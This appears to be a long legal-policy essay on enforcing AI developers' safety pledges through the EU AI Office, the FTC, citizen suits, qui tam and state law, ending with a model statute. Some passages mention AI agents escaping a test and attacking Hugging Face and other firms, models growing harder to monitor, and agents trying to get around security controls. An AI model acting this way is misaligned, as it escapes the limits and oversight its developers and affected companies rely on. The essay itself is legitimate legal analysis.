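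*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

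### Does the Act cover an escape from a test?

The companies may have a good defense, because the EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The European Commission makes the same point on its website, in *Scope and objectives*. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from a test as one that its developer has put into service. A Commission official replied that the office would not police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

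The comparison is a better reason to want the Act to apply than to believe that it does. The research exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this gives the Commission little help. The Act defines such testing as testing a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI's agents were not intended to attack Hugging Face.

The Commission would have a stronger case if the developer later sold the same model in Europe, because by then the developer would have been required to assess the danger that the escape revealed. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. That weakens the argument that the Act doesn't apply, though a cautious company may report more than it has to.

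Whether the EU AI Act covers a company's internal use of a model matters for some safety pledges. The safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, concerned OpenAI's use of the model inside the company. Using a model for everyday work is arguably no longer testing, and the Act covers a system that a company puts into service for its own use. But it covers such use only "in the Union", so it may not cover use by engineers in San Francisco.

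### What counts as deception

The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce, and the FTC can rely on either ground. The Act has no rules specifically about AI.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that any customer lost money. It reasons that consumers are likely to be worse off when a false claim influences their choices.

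Under this test, the FTC can act early on a broken promise. In 2000 Toysmart, an online toy shop that was going out of business, offered its customer list for sale after promising never to share customers' information. The FTC sued before anyone had bought the list.

The FTC has also brought many cases over privacy policies, which hardly anyone reads. A safety framework's obscurity may therefore be less of a problem for the FTC than for a subscriber, who usually has to show that the pledge influenced her. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a developer could try to rebut that presumption by arguing that a promise about biological weapons does not affect which chatbot people choose.

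A developer that deletes its safety pledge the day before a release might escape a deception claim over new customers, who never saw the pledge, but existing customers are different. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics, with rewriting its privacy policy and applying the new version to information it had collected under the old one. The FTC called this unfair, and the company settled. A customer who had prepaid for a year because of a safety pledge would be in a similar position.

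### What counts as unfair

The FTC can bring an unfairness case without a false statement, but it must show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

The FTC can find a practice unfair even if it rarely injures anyone. In 1984 it held that International Harvester had acted unfairly by failing to warn farmers properly that its tractors could spray hot fuel at a driver who loosened the fuel cap. The company had sold about 1.3 million of these tractors, and the FTC knew of about a dozen serious injuries, one of them fatal, which is roughly one injury for every 100,000 tractors. But those were separate accidents, like the skin cancers in NRDC's case, rather than a small chance of one epidemic.

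The FTC tried to extend the test to improbable harm in a case against LabMD, a medical laboratory. A file with information about some 9,300 patients had ended up on a file-sharing network, but the FTC could not identify a patient who had suffered for it. In 2016 it held that a practice can be "likely" to cause injury if the possible harm is large, even when the chance of it is low. That reading would suit a case about catastrophic risk. However, when the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the FTC's order on hold, it doubted that "likely" could describe a low-probability harm.

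In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) the same court threw out the order for a different reason. The FTC had told the laboratory to set up a reasonable security program but had not specified what the laboratory had to do or stop doing. An order to make an AI model "reasonably safe" would probably fail for the same reason.

### What the FTC can order

The FTC can order a company to stop a practice after its own administrative proceedings, and it can ask a federal judge for an injunction while those proceedings continue. The judge weighs the FTC's chance of winning and the public interest. Unlike a private plaintiff, the FTC does not have to prove irreparable harm. Congress wrote this test into the statute, so *Starbucks v. McKinney*, which required labor officials to meet the ordinary test for injunctions, should not displace it.

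The FTC has much less power to take money. It sued Scott Tucker, whose companies made short-term loans online and obscured the terms, so someone who borrowed $300 and expected to repay $390 could end up paying $975. A judge ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award, holding that a provision allowing the FTC to seek an "injunction" does not let it recover money.

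The FTC can still win refunds, but the process is slower because it must first obtain an administrative order and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim.

A developer that breaks a safety pledge could pay nothing the first time but come under an FTC order that exposes it to a very large penalty if it breaks another. Facebook paid nothing when it accepted an FTC order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. That was about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue, three times the AI Act's maximum percentage.

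The FTC has even had models deleted. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to delete the facial-recognition models it had built with users' photos. Deletion suits a model built from data the company should not have used, but it suits the missing filter less well because the developer can add one later.

### The FTC's inquiry

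The FTC had confirmed by September 30, 2026, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to reports summarized by Bot Mutiny. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, for documents about safety incidents. No complaint or settlement had become public by early December.

The FTC did not need proof of a violation to start investigating. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court said an agency may investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. By contrast, a private plaintiff like Hunt can see a company's internal records only if his case survives a motion to dismiss.

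### The missing filter

If the hypothetical developer sells its unfiltered model in Europe and the United States, the research exemption no longer applies, because the model is on the market.

The AI Office would have to show that the developer had failed to reduce a systemic risk adequately. The developer's test results and its missing filter would be strong evidence. If the developer had signed the code, it would have to send the office a report on the model around the time of release, so the office might learn of the gap within weeks. Except in urgent cases, the developer would normally get at least ten working days to respond before the office required it to withdraw the model.

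In practice the Commission may take much longer. In December 2023 it opened proceedings against the social network X under another new law, the Digital Services Act, within months of that law's main duties taking effect. It fined the company two years later.

The fine might not be large enough to deter the developer. In the earlier hypothetical, the developer has $2.4 billion in annual revenue, so the maximum fine is $72 million. That is more than the $50 million it saved by leaving out the filter, but less than the $200 million or more it earned by launching three months early. Withdrawal would therefore be a greater threat than the fine. But the Act's penalty for refusing to withdraw the model would be another fine with the same maximum.

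The FTC could bring a deception case immediately if the developer's website still promised the filter. But the developer could end the deception by deleting the promise and admitting that the filter was missing. To keep the model offline, the FTC would probably have to argue that selling it was unfair, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of an epidemic might not make injury "likely" enough.

| | EU AI Office | FTC |
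|---|---|---|
| What it must prove | The developer did not adequately reduce a systemic risk | The pledge misled consumers about something material, or the release was likely to cause substantial injury |
| How it could take the model offline | By requiring withdrawal | By persuading a judge |
| Maximum fine for a first breach | $72 million | Usually none |
| Where the order would apply | The EU | The United States |

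The last row limits both regulators, since a terrorist could use the same model in another country.

### Staff and information

The AI Office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is little more than one safety specialist for each company that received a request in August. Pour Demain, a think tank cited by Christoph, recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The FTC has a little over a thousand employees to enforce consumer protection and competition law across the US economy.

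The AI Office can get outside help from the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* of 60 experts, which held a special meeting in October about models escaping control. But the European Commission (2026) does not expect its planned center for evaluating models to operate until 2027. Until then, the Commission will depend heavily on tests that the companies designed and ran.

Uuk describes an open letter in which several advocacy groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, objected that the strictest EU duties rest on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results itself. According to Bot Mutiny, the scientific panel also worried that many incidents go unreported.

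A regulator can partly overcome its dependence on the developer's information. It can punish a company for misleading replies, and the AI Office has a confidential channel for whistleblowers. A regulator can also compare what thirty companies say about the same danger, which no single plaintiff could do. These tools are better at exposing a lie than at finding a danger the company never tested for. Every plaintiff in the earlier cases also depended on the developer's information, and most had no power to demand it.

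### If the regulator does nothing

A regulator with enough staff and evidence can still decide not to act, and its decision depends heavily on who is in charge. In 2024 the FTC's commissioners voted three to two to bring a case against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake product reviews. The resulting order barred Rytr from selling a review-writing service. In December 2025, after a change of administration, the FTC set the order aside, citing the president's plan for promoting AI, although Rytr's tool had not become any safer.

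The usual argument for leaving enforcement to public officials is that enforcement should respond to elections, and the majority in *TransUnion* preferred them to private lawyers for that reason. Voters who dislike an official's choices can replace the people who appointed her, but this check works better for fake reviews than for an AI release that could cause an epidemic before the next election.

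Having two regulators helps because the EU can act when the US won't. The Trump administration has criticized the EU's digital rules, but Tech Policy Press reports that the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google anyway. The Commission may find it harder to recall a popular American model than to fine its maker, because a recall would also take the model away from European businesses.

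People who think a regulator should have acted have little recourse. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injection. The agency refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act either.

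Anyone can use the EU AI Office's complaint tool, but a complaint does not oblige the office to act. A private person who asks an EU court to intervene generally has to show that the matter concerns her individually, a rule much like the one that defeated Hunt. In *Carvalho v. Parliament and Council* (2021), families argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak, and the EU's highest court turned them away because climate change affects everybody.

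Approved consumer groups in Europe may also be able to enforce the AI Act, which is covered by the EU's Representative Actions Directive. Such a group can ask a national court to stop a violation that "may harm" consumers collectively, without proving that any of them has lost anything. No group appears to have tried this against the developer of a general-purpose model.

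## Letting citizens enforce a safety duty by statute: Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw

Since 1970, Congress has put citizen suits into most major US environmental laws so that private people can enforce a public duty when regulators do nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. Laidlaw Environmental Services (TOC), Inc.* (2000) shows how such a suit can succeed even when nobody can prove any damage.

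In 1986 Laidlaw bought a hazardous waste incinerator in Roebuck, South Carolina. Its Clean Water Act permit allowed it to release treated water into the North Tyger River if the daily average for mercury was no more than 1.3 parts per billion. Laidlaw broke its mercury limits 489 times between 1987 and 1995, but the trial judge found that these violations had caused no health risk and no demonstrated harm to the river.

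In April 1992 Friends of the Earth and a local group warned Laidlaw that they would sue. The Clean Water Act requires 60 days' notice, and it blocks a citizen suit if the government is already "diligently prosecuting" the violation. Laidlaw's lawyer therefore asked the state's environmental department to sue the company, drafted the department's complaint and paid the filing fee. On the last day of the notice period, the department settled for $100,000 and a promise to make "every effort" to comply, without having calculated how much Laidlaw gained by violating its permit. The judge held that this was not diligent prosecution and let the citizens' suit proceed.

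The gain was $1,092,581. The judge imposed a further penalty of $405,800, about $830 for each mercury violation, but refused an injunction because Laidlaw had mostly complied since August 1992.

### Why the residents had standing

The Supreme Court rejected, by seven votes to two, Laidlaw's argument that pollution that did no harm could not have injured anyone. Justice Ginsburg wrote that the plaintiffs had to show an injury to themselves, not to the environment. Kenneth Lee Curtis, who lived half a mile from the plant, said he would like to fish and swim in the river as he had when he was a teenager, but was worried about the discharges. Another resident had given up picnics and birdwatching there. A homeowner believed the pollution had lowered the value of her house. The Court accepted these concerns as injuries because they were reasonable and directly affected the residents' recreation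 and property.

The decision is hard to reconcile with *Clapper*, in which fear of surveillance did not give the plaintiffs standing. The Court in *Clapper* explained that Laidlaw had admittedly been releasing the pollutants, so the only question was whether it was reasonable to stay away from the river. The *Clapper* plaintiffs did not know whether the government was listening to them. Someone who can prove that an AI developer is currently breaking its pledge has met part of the test, but she must also show that the breach has reasonably led her to stop using something, as Laidlaw's neighbors stopped using the river.

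*Laidlaw* was a change of direction for the Court, whose environmental standing decisions of the 1990s had all gone against the plaintiffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Pendulum Swings Back*. *Standing in Environmental Citizen Suits*, a law review article, links the ruling to *FEC v. Akins*, in which voters sought information from a lobbying group, because both decisions took a broad view of injury.

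### How a payment to the Treasury helped the residents

Laidlaw also argued that the residents would gain nothing from a penalty, because the money goes to the US Treasury. The Supreme Court answered that a penalty helps a polluter's neighbors if it persuades the polluter to stop, and that a company that has paid one "will surely think twice before polluting again".

This reasoning works only if the violation is continuing when the plaintiffs sue. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), the Court had ruled that a group lacked standing to sue over a manufacturer's late reports on toxic chemicals. The manufacturer had filed the reports before the group sued, so there was no ongoing violation for a penalty to stop. A developer that installed its missing filter during a 60-day notice period could escape a federal citizen suit in the same way.

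The penalty also has to be large enough to deter violations. The Court accepted that a penalty's deterrent effect could be too "insubstantial" or "remote" to support standing, but did not say where the threshold is. The hypothetical developer could argue that a $1 million penalty, which its early launch would cover in about 11 hours, would not change its behavior and so would not help the plaintiff. A legislature that keeps the penalty low to reassure the industry may also weaken the plaintiffs' standing.

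### Justice Scalia's dissent

Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, thought the residents' evidence was flimsy. When Laidlaw's lawyers questioned Curtis, he admitted that he had not been to the river since he was "a kid" and that pollution was not why he had stayed away. Linda Moore, who said she would hike, swim and camp there if it were clean, had visited twice. Scalia wrote that the majority had made the injury requirement "a sham", because an environmental group can nearly always find a member who lives near a factory.

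He also doubted that the penalty would protect anyone. He argued that companies fear future penalties rather than ones they have already paid, and that the state's lawsuit had given Laidlaw every reason to expect more. The majority replied that a threat deters only if somebody carries it out, and that the state's $100,000 penalty was far too small to take away Laidlaw's gain.

Scalia's broadest objection was to private citizens enforcing the law. He called the citizen plaintiff a "self-appointed mini-EPA" that could choose its targets, threaten them with penalties far larger than its own injury, and settle for payments to projects it favored. Officials could prevent a citizen suit only by suing the company themselves, so they could not decide that a violation deserved no lawsuit. The majority pointed out that the Justice Department had supported the residents in all three courts.

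Scalia was right about the evidence, and today's more conservative Court might not accept testimony as thin as Curtis's. Scalia's argument about deterrence is less convincing, because a company that sees its neighbors win one penalty will expect them to sue again.

### Who are the river's users for an AI model?

Laidlaw's plant discharged into a river that particular people used, and they could say what they had stopped doing there because of the discharges. For an AI model, the closest match is probably a customer who has cut back on using it. Suppose a developer promises to monitor its coding agents for attempts to get around security controls, and a small company lets one of these agents work on its servers. The company learns that the monitoring is not running and goes back to doing the work by hand. The company's concern is reasonable, the breach is continuing, and an order to restore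 the monitoring would let the company use the agent again. A mother who stops her son from using a chatbot because the promised age protections are missing would be in a similar position.

Some people who never bought the product are also close enough to have standing. A software company that must strengthen its defenses because OpenAI's agents have attacked similar firms is like a homeowner downstream from the plant.

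The missing biological filter is a harder case. Subscribers can still write emails. A resident might avoid crowded trains for fear of an epidemic, but nothing from the model has reached the trains, whereas Laidlaw was putting mercury in the river. A federal judge would probably treat her like the plaintiffs in *Clapper*.

Anyone who sues on this basis should keep records of how they used the model before they stopped. Server logs and invoices would be harder to challenge than testimony from memory, such as Curtis's about fishing.

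### Citizen suits and fixed damages

Congress could copy the Clean Water Act and let anyone "adversely affected" by a broken safety pledge sue, though it could not open the federal courts to every worried resident. *TransUnion* stopped people from collecting damages for a risk that never harmed them. Citizen suits should survive that ruling because the plaintiffs seek an injunction or a penalty while the violation continues. In December 2024 the full Fifth Circuit left in place a $14.25 million penalty that two environmental groups had won against ExxonMobil over air pollution near Houston.

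The duty would have to be as specific as the mercury limit of 1.3 parts per billion. In 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for San Francisco in a dispute over its sewage permit, holding that the EPA could not simply make the city responsible for the quality of the water, but had to say what the city must do. That decision interprets the Clean Water Act, but it shows why a promise to keep risks "sufficiently minimized" would be hard to enforce. A promise to run a named filter is much closer to the mercury limit in specificity.

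Fixed statutory damages would work poorly in federal court, where *TransUnion* would limit them to people with a concrete harm, but they can work in state court. Illinois lets people collect $1,000 or more from companies that take their fingerprints or face scans without following its consent rules. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had scanned her 14-year-old son's thumb for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court let her proceed without showing any harm beyond the violation.

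Fixed sums can add up to excessive liability, as they did under the same law. In 2023 the court held that each scan was a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe its employees $17 billion. Illinois legislators responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery. If a law awarded $1,000 to each of the hypothetical developer's ten million subscribers, the developer would owe $10 billion, four times its annual revenue, for skipping a $50 million filter.

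### A right to a proper procedure

A legislature could also require a developer to take steps such as getting and publishing an outside risk assessment before it releases a model without a promised safeguard. Someone who sued over a missing assessment would not have to prove that the assessment would have stopped the release.

*Massachusetts v. EPA* supports this idea. Massachusetts was losing coastal land to the rising sea and wanted the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Congress had given people the right to challenge the agency's refusal. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that a plaintiff with this kind of procedural right can sue "without meeting all the normal standards for redressability and immediacy", so it was enough that the EPA might reconsider.

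The Court also rejected the argument that regulating American cars was pointless while China and India increased their emissions, since a partial reduction would still help. Hunt could not use this precedent because no statute had authorized his challenge, but a statute on AI could provide that authorization.

The Court held in *Summers* that a procedural right does not give a plaintiff standing in federal court without a concrete interest behind it, and few plaintiffs in AI cases have an interest as tangible as Massachusetts's in its disappearing coastline. The Court also gave Massachusetts "special solicitude" because it was a state, an idea that several justices have since questioned. Both *Massachusetts* and *Summers* concerned government agencies, so it is unclear whether a court would relax the standing rules in a suit over a private company's procedures. A legislature could reduce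 that uncertainty by requiring an agency to approve each exception to a company's safety framework, because the lawsuit would then be against the agency.

### Suing on the government's behalf

In a qui tam suit, a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money recovered. The most important example is the False Claims Act of 1863, which covers fraud against the federal government. The person who sues usually gets 15 to 25 percent if the government takes over the case and 25 to 30 percent if it does not.

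Jonathan Stevens used this law against his former employer, Vermont's environmental agency. He said it had exaggerated the hours its staff spent on federally funded projects, though he had suffered no loss himself. Four months after dissenting in *Laidlaw*, Justice Scalia (2000) wrote the Court's opinion in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens*, which held that Stevens had standing. Congress had in effect transferred part of the government's claim to him, so he could sue over the government's injury. The prospect of a reward was not enough by itself, because someone who bets on a lawsuit also has a stake in its outcome but has no standing.

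Scalia found strong historical support for rewarding private people who sue over an offense. A 1331 English statute rewarded people who reported traders for selling goods after a fair had closed. The first US Congress let informers sue for half the fine when somebody failed to file a census return. Those offenses cost the government little or nothing, which suggests that Congress could offer a reward for suing over a broken safety pledge.

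*Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010) supports that reading. Raymond Stauffer, a patent lawyer, noticed that Brooks Brothers was selling bow ties marked with patents that had expired in the 1950s. At the time, a qui tam law gave informers half the fine for false marking. The appeals court for patent cases held that breaking the law injured the United States, and that Stauffer could sue over that injury. But after a court ruled that the fine of up to $500 applied to each mislabeled item, people filed hundreds of these suits, and Congress abolished the reward in 2011.

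The False Claims Act can already apply to some safety pledges. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle claims that it had misled the government about its compliance with cybersecurity rules. Brian Markus, a former employee who brought the case, received $2.61 million. An engineer might bring a similar case if they knew that a developer had sold the government an unfiltered model while certifying that the filter was running.

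Qui tam suits now face a different constitutional challenge, based on the President's powers under Article II. Justice Kennedy raised but did not answer a similar question about citizen suits in *Laidlaw*. The defendants in a Medicare fraud case argued that people who sue for the government are federal officers whom the President must appoint. In *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, decided on September 1, Judge Branch (2026) rejected that argument for the Eleventh Circuit because the role lasts only as long as one case. The court sent the defendants' broader argument, that such suits take law enforcement away from the President, back to the lower court. In *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects the issue to reach the Supreme Court, where three justices have already expressed doubts.

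The government's best answer to the Article II objection to qui tam suits is that it keeps control of them. Brook Jackson, who had worked on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, brought a False Claims Act case about how the trials were run. The government first declined to join, then intervened and asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly because it conflicted with public-health policy. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on November 13 in an opinion by Judge Willett, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.* (2026). The government's power to seek dismissal makes qui tam suits easier to defend under Article II, but an administration friendly to an AI developer could also use it to end a suit against that developer.

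### Public-interest groups in the District of Columbia

The District of Columbia's consumer-protection law goes further than California's. It lets a public-interest organization sue on behalf of consumers if those consumers could sue themselves and the organization has a sufficient connection to their interests. A practice can be deceptive under this law even if it didn't mislead or damage anyone.

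In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Hormel Foods* (2021), an animal-welfare group challenged advertisements for "Natural Choice" meat. The District of Columbia's highest local court held that the group did not need an Article III injury, since Article III does not bind the local courts. *TransUnion* is therefore not an obstacle there.

In 2024 the same court revived a suit that accused Coca-Cola of presenting itself as more environmentally friendly than it was. The trial judge had dismissed the case, partly because many of the company's statements were aspirational. Developers often describe their safety goals in similar language, so the ruling could be very important to a group suing over a safety pledge. But as with other deception claims, the developer could comply by withdrawing the pledge.

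| Type of suit | In federal court after *TransUnion* | In a state or D.C. court |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen suit | Only for someone the breach affects personally, and only if it is continuing | Any resident, if the legislature allows it |
| Fixed damages | Only for someone with a concrete harm | For the violation alone, if the statute allows it |
| Procedural right | Easier rules on timing and redress, but the plaintiff needs a concrete interest | Depends on the statute |
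| Qui tam | No personal injury needed, unless the Article II challenge succeeds | Possible under state law, which Article II does not restrict |
| Suit by a public-interest group | Only if the group or a member has an injury | No injury needed in D.C. |

### What the AI bills would allow

The best-known AI bills do not let citizens sue to enforce safety duties, as the statute in *Laidlaw* did. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let only officials enforce developers' safety duties. An early version let the attorney general seek penalties before any harm occurred. After Anthropic objected, legislators limited most penalties to violations that had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, though the attorney general could still have sought an injunction. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of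 the computing power used to train the model.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let individuals as well as officials sue AI developers in federal court. It treats AI systems as products and would allow suits when a product does not meet an express promise, which could include a specific safety pledge. But an individual would have to show that this failure had harmed her, so the bill would not help the hypothetical resident.

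The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that the advocacy group published in July. Victims could sue individually or as a class without proving that the developer was careless or the model defective, and the developer could not force them into arbitration. But developers would be liable only after a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The institute argues that this liability would push developers to make models safe before release, though the argument is less convincing for a disaster that would cost far more than the developer could pay.

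In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei outlines legislation that would act earlier. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. These measures rely on officials and evaluators rather than lawsuits by the public. They could prevent more harm than a citizen suit if the government uses them, but residents would have no recourse if it doesn't.

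### Objections to private enforcement

The bow-tie cases show that a reward for suing can attract people who care mainly about the reward. English informers had the same reputation, and Parliament abolished the last of their suits in 1951. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, made a similar complaint in *United States ex rel. Penelow v. Janssen Products* (2025), telling an appeals court that financial rewards, not the public interest, drive people who sue for the government. A legislature can avoid most of this problem by sending the whole penalty to the treasury and paying a successful plaintiff only her legal costs. But fewer people will then sue, and an engineer who risks her career to expose a missing filter may deserve more than her legal costs.

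Private suits can also conflict. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns that judges without technical expertise could make pivotal decisions about AI, and that dozens of different state laws would be especially hard on small companies. It also predicts "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safety. A state legislature can send every case to the same court, let the first suit over a breach block the others, and exempt small developers. Courts in different states could still issue different orders, and only Congress can fully prevent that.

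The disclosure objection is harder to answer. Ramakrishnan argues that no change to the liability rules can adequately fix developers' incentive to avoid learning about dangers. A law about broken pledges reduces the problem because it punishes the missing safeguard rather than knowledge of the danger. But if the safeguard is required only above some threshold, the developer still has a reason to avoid finding out whether its model has crossed it, and the best answer to that is to require outside testing.

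Scalia also worried that private plaintiffs take decisions away from elected officials. To address this, a legislature can let the attorney general take over a case or ask a judge to dismiss it. That power needs a limit, or a developer could arrange a friendly settlement with the government, as Laidlaw did.

### A provision for the missing filter

California already lets private people sue to enforce one safety law even if they haven't been injured. Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that cause cancer. Anyone acting in the public interest can sue after giving officials 60 days' notice. A plaintiff who alleges a missing warning must also certify that a qualified person has reviewed the facts. The law has attracted many suits that critics consider trivial, partly because the plaintiff keeps a quarter of the penalty.

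A state could combine parts of Proposition 65 with parts of the Clean Water Act:

1. A large developer must publish a framework that names a specific, testable safeguard against biological weapons and the threshold at which it applies. An outside evaluator must test each new model against that threshold.
2. The developer may not offer a model above the threshold unless the safeguard is running. A weaker framework takes effect only 60 days after publication.
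3. Any resident of the state may sue over a breach, whether or not it has harmed anyone, after giving the developer and the attorney general 14 days' notice and an expert's statement supporting the claim.
4. The attorney general may take over the case, or ask the judge to dismiss it for reasons given in public. A settlement with the state blocks the resident's suit only if it gets the safeguard running and takes away the developer's gain.
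5. If the safeguard is missing, the judge must order the developer to stop offering the model in the state until the safeguard works.
6. The developer must pay the state between one and three times what it gained from the breach. A successful plaintiff gets her legal costs and no share of the penalty.
7. One named court hears all these cases, and the first suit over a breach blocks later ones.
8. A developer that reports its own breach and withdraws the model within two days pays no penalty.

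In the hypothetical release, the outside test confirms that the model has crossed the threshold and nobody disputes that the filter is missing, which proves the breach. The statute gives the worried resident a cause of action. She also has standing if the state's constitution, like California's, does not require an injury. Moving the case to federal court would probably only delay her.

She would not have to show that an epidemic was likely, because the provision specifies what the judge should order once the breach is clear. The order would also be specific enough to obey, since it would name the filter listed in the framework. If she gave notice on the day of the release and the judge ruled a month later, the model would be offline for the remaining 60 days until the filter was ready. At the earlier figure of $1 billion in expected harm per year, stopping the model everywhere for those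 60 days would avoid about $165 million in expected harm. The Clean Water Act's 60-day notice period would use up most of the roughly 90 days between the release and the filter being ready. Congress recognized a similar problem with some toxic pollutants and let citizens sue over them immediately after giving notice.

The penalty should be large enough to deter the developer. If launching three months early was worth $200 million, one month on sale was worth about $67 million, so the developer would owe between $67 million and $200 million. A developer that expected to escape the penalty half the time would still profit on average if the penalty were only $67 million. The judge would need to set it above $133 million to make the breach unprofitable. Laidlaw's two penalties together came to less than half of what it had gained from its violations.

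The order would affect the model only within the state, unless the developer found it simpler to withdraw the model everywhere. The provision would also do little about a model whose weights the developer had already published. For open-weight models, the state could require the outside test and the working filter before publication, and let residents sue as soon as the developer announced a release date without having met those requirements.
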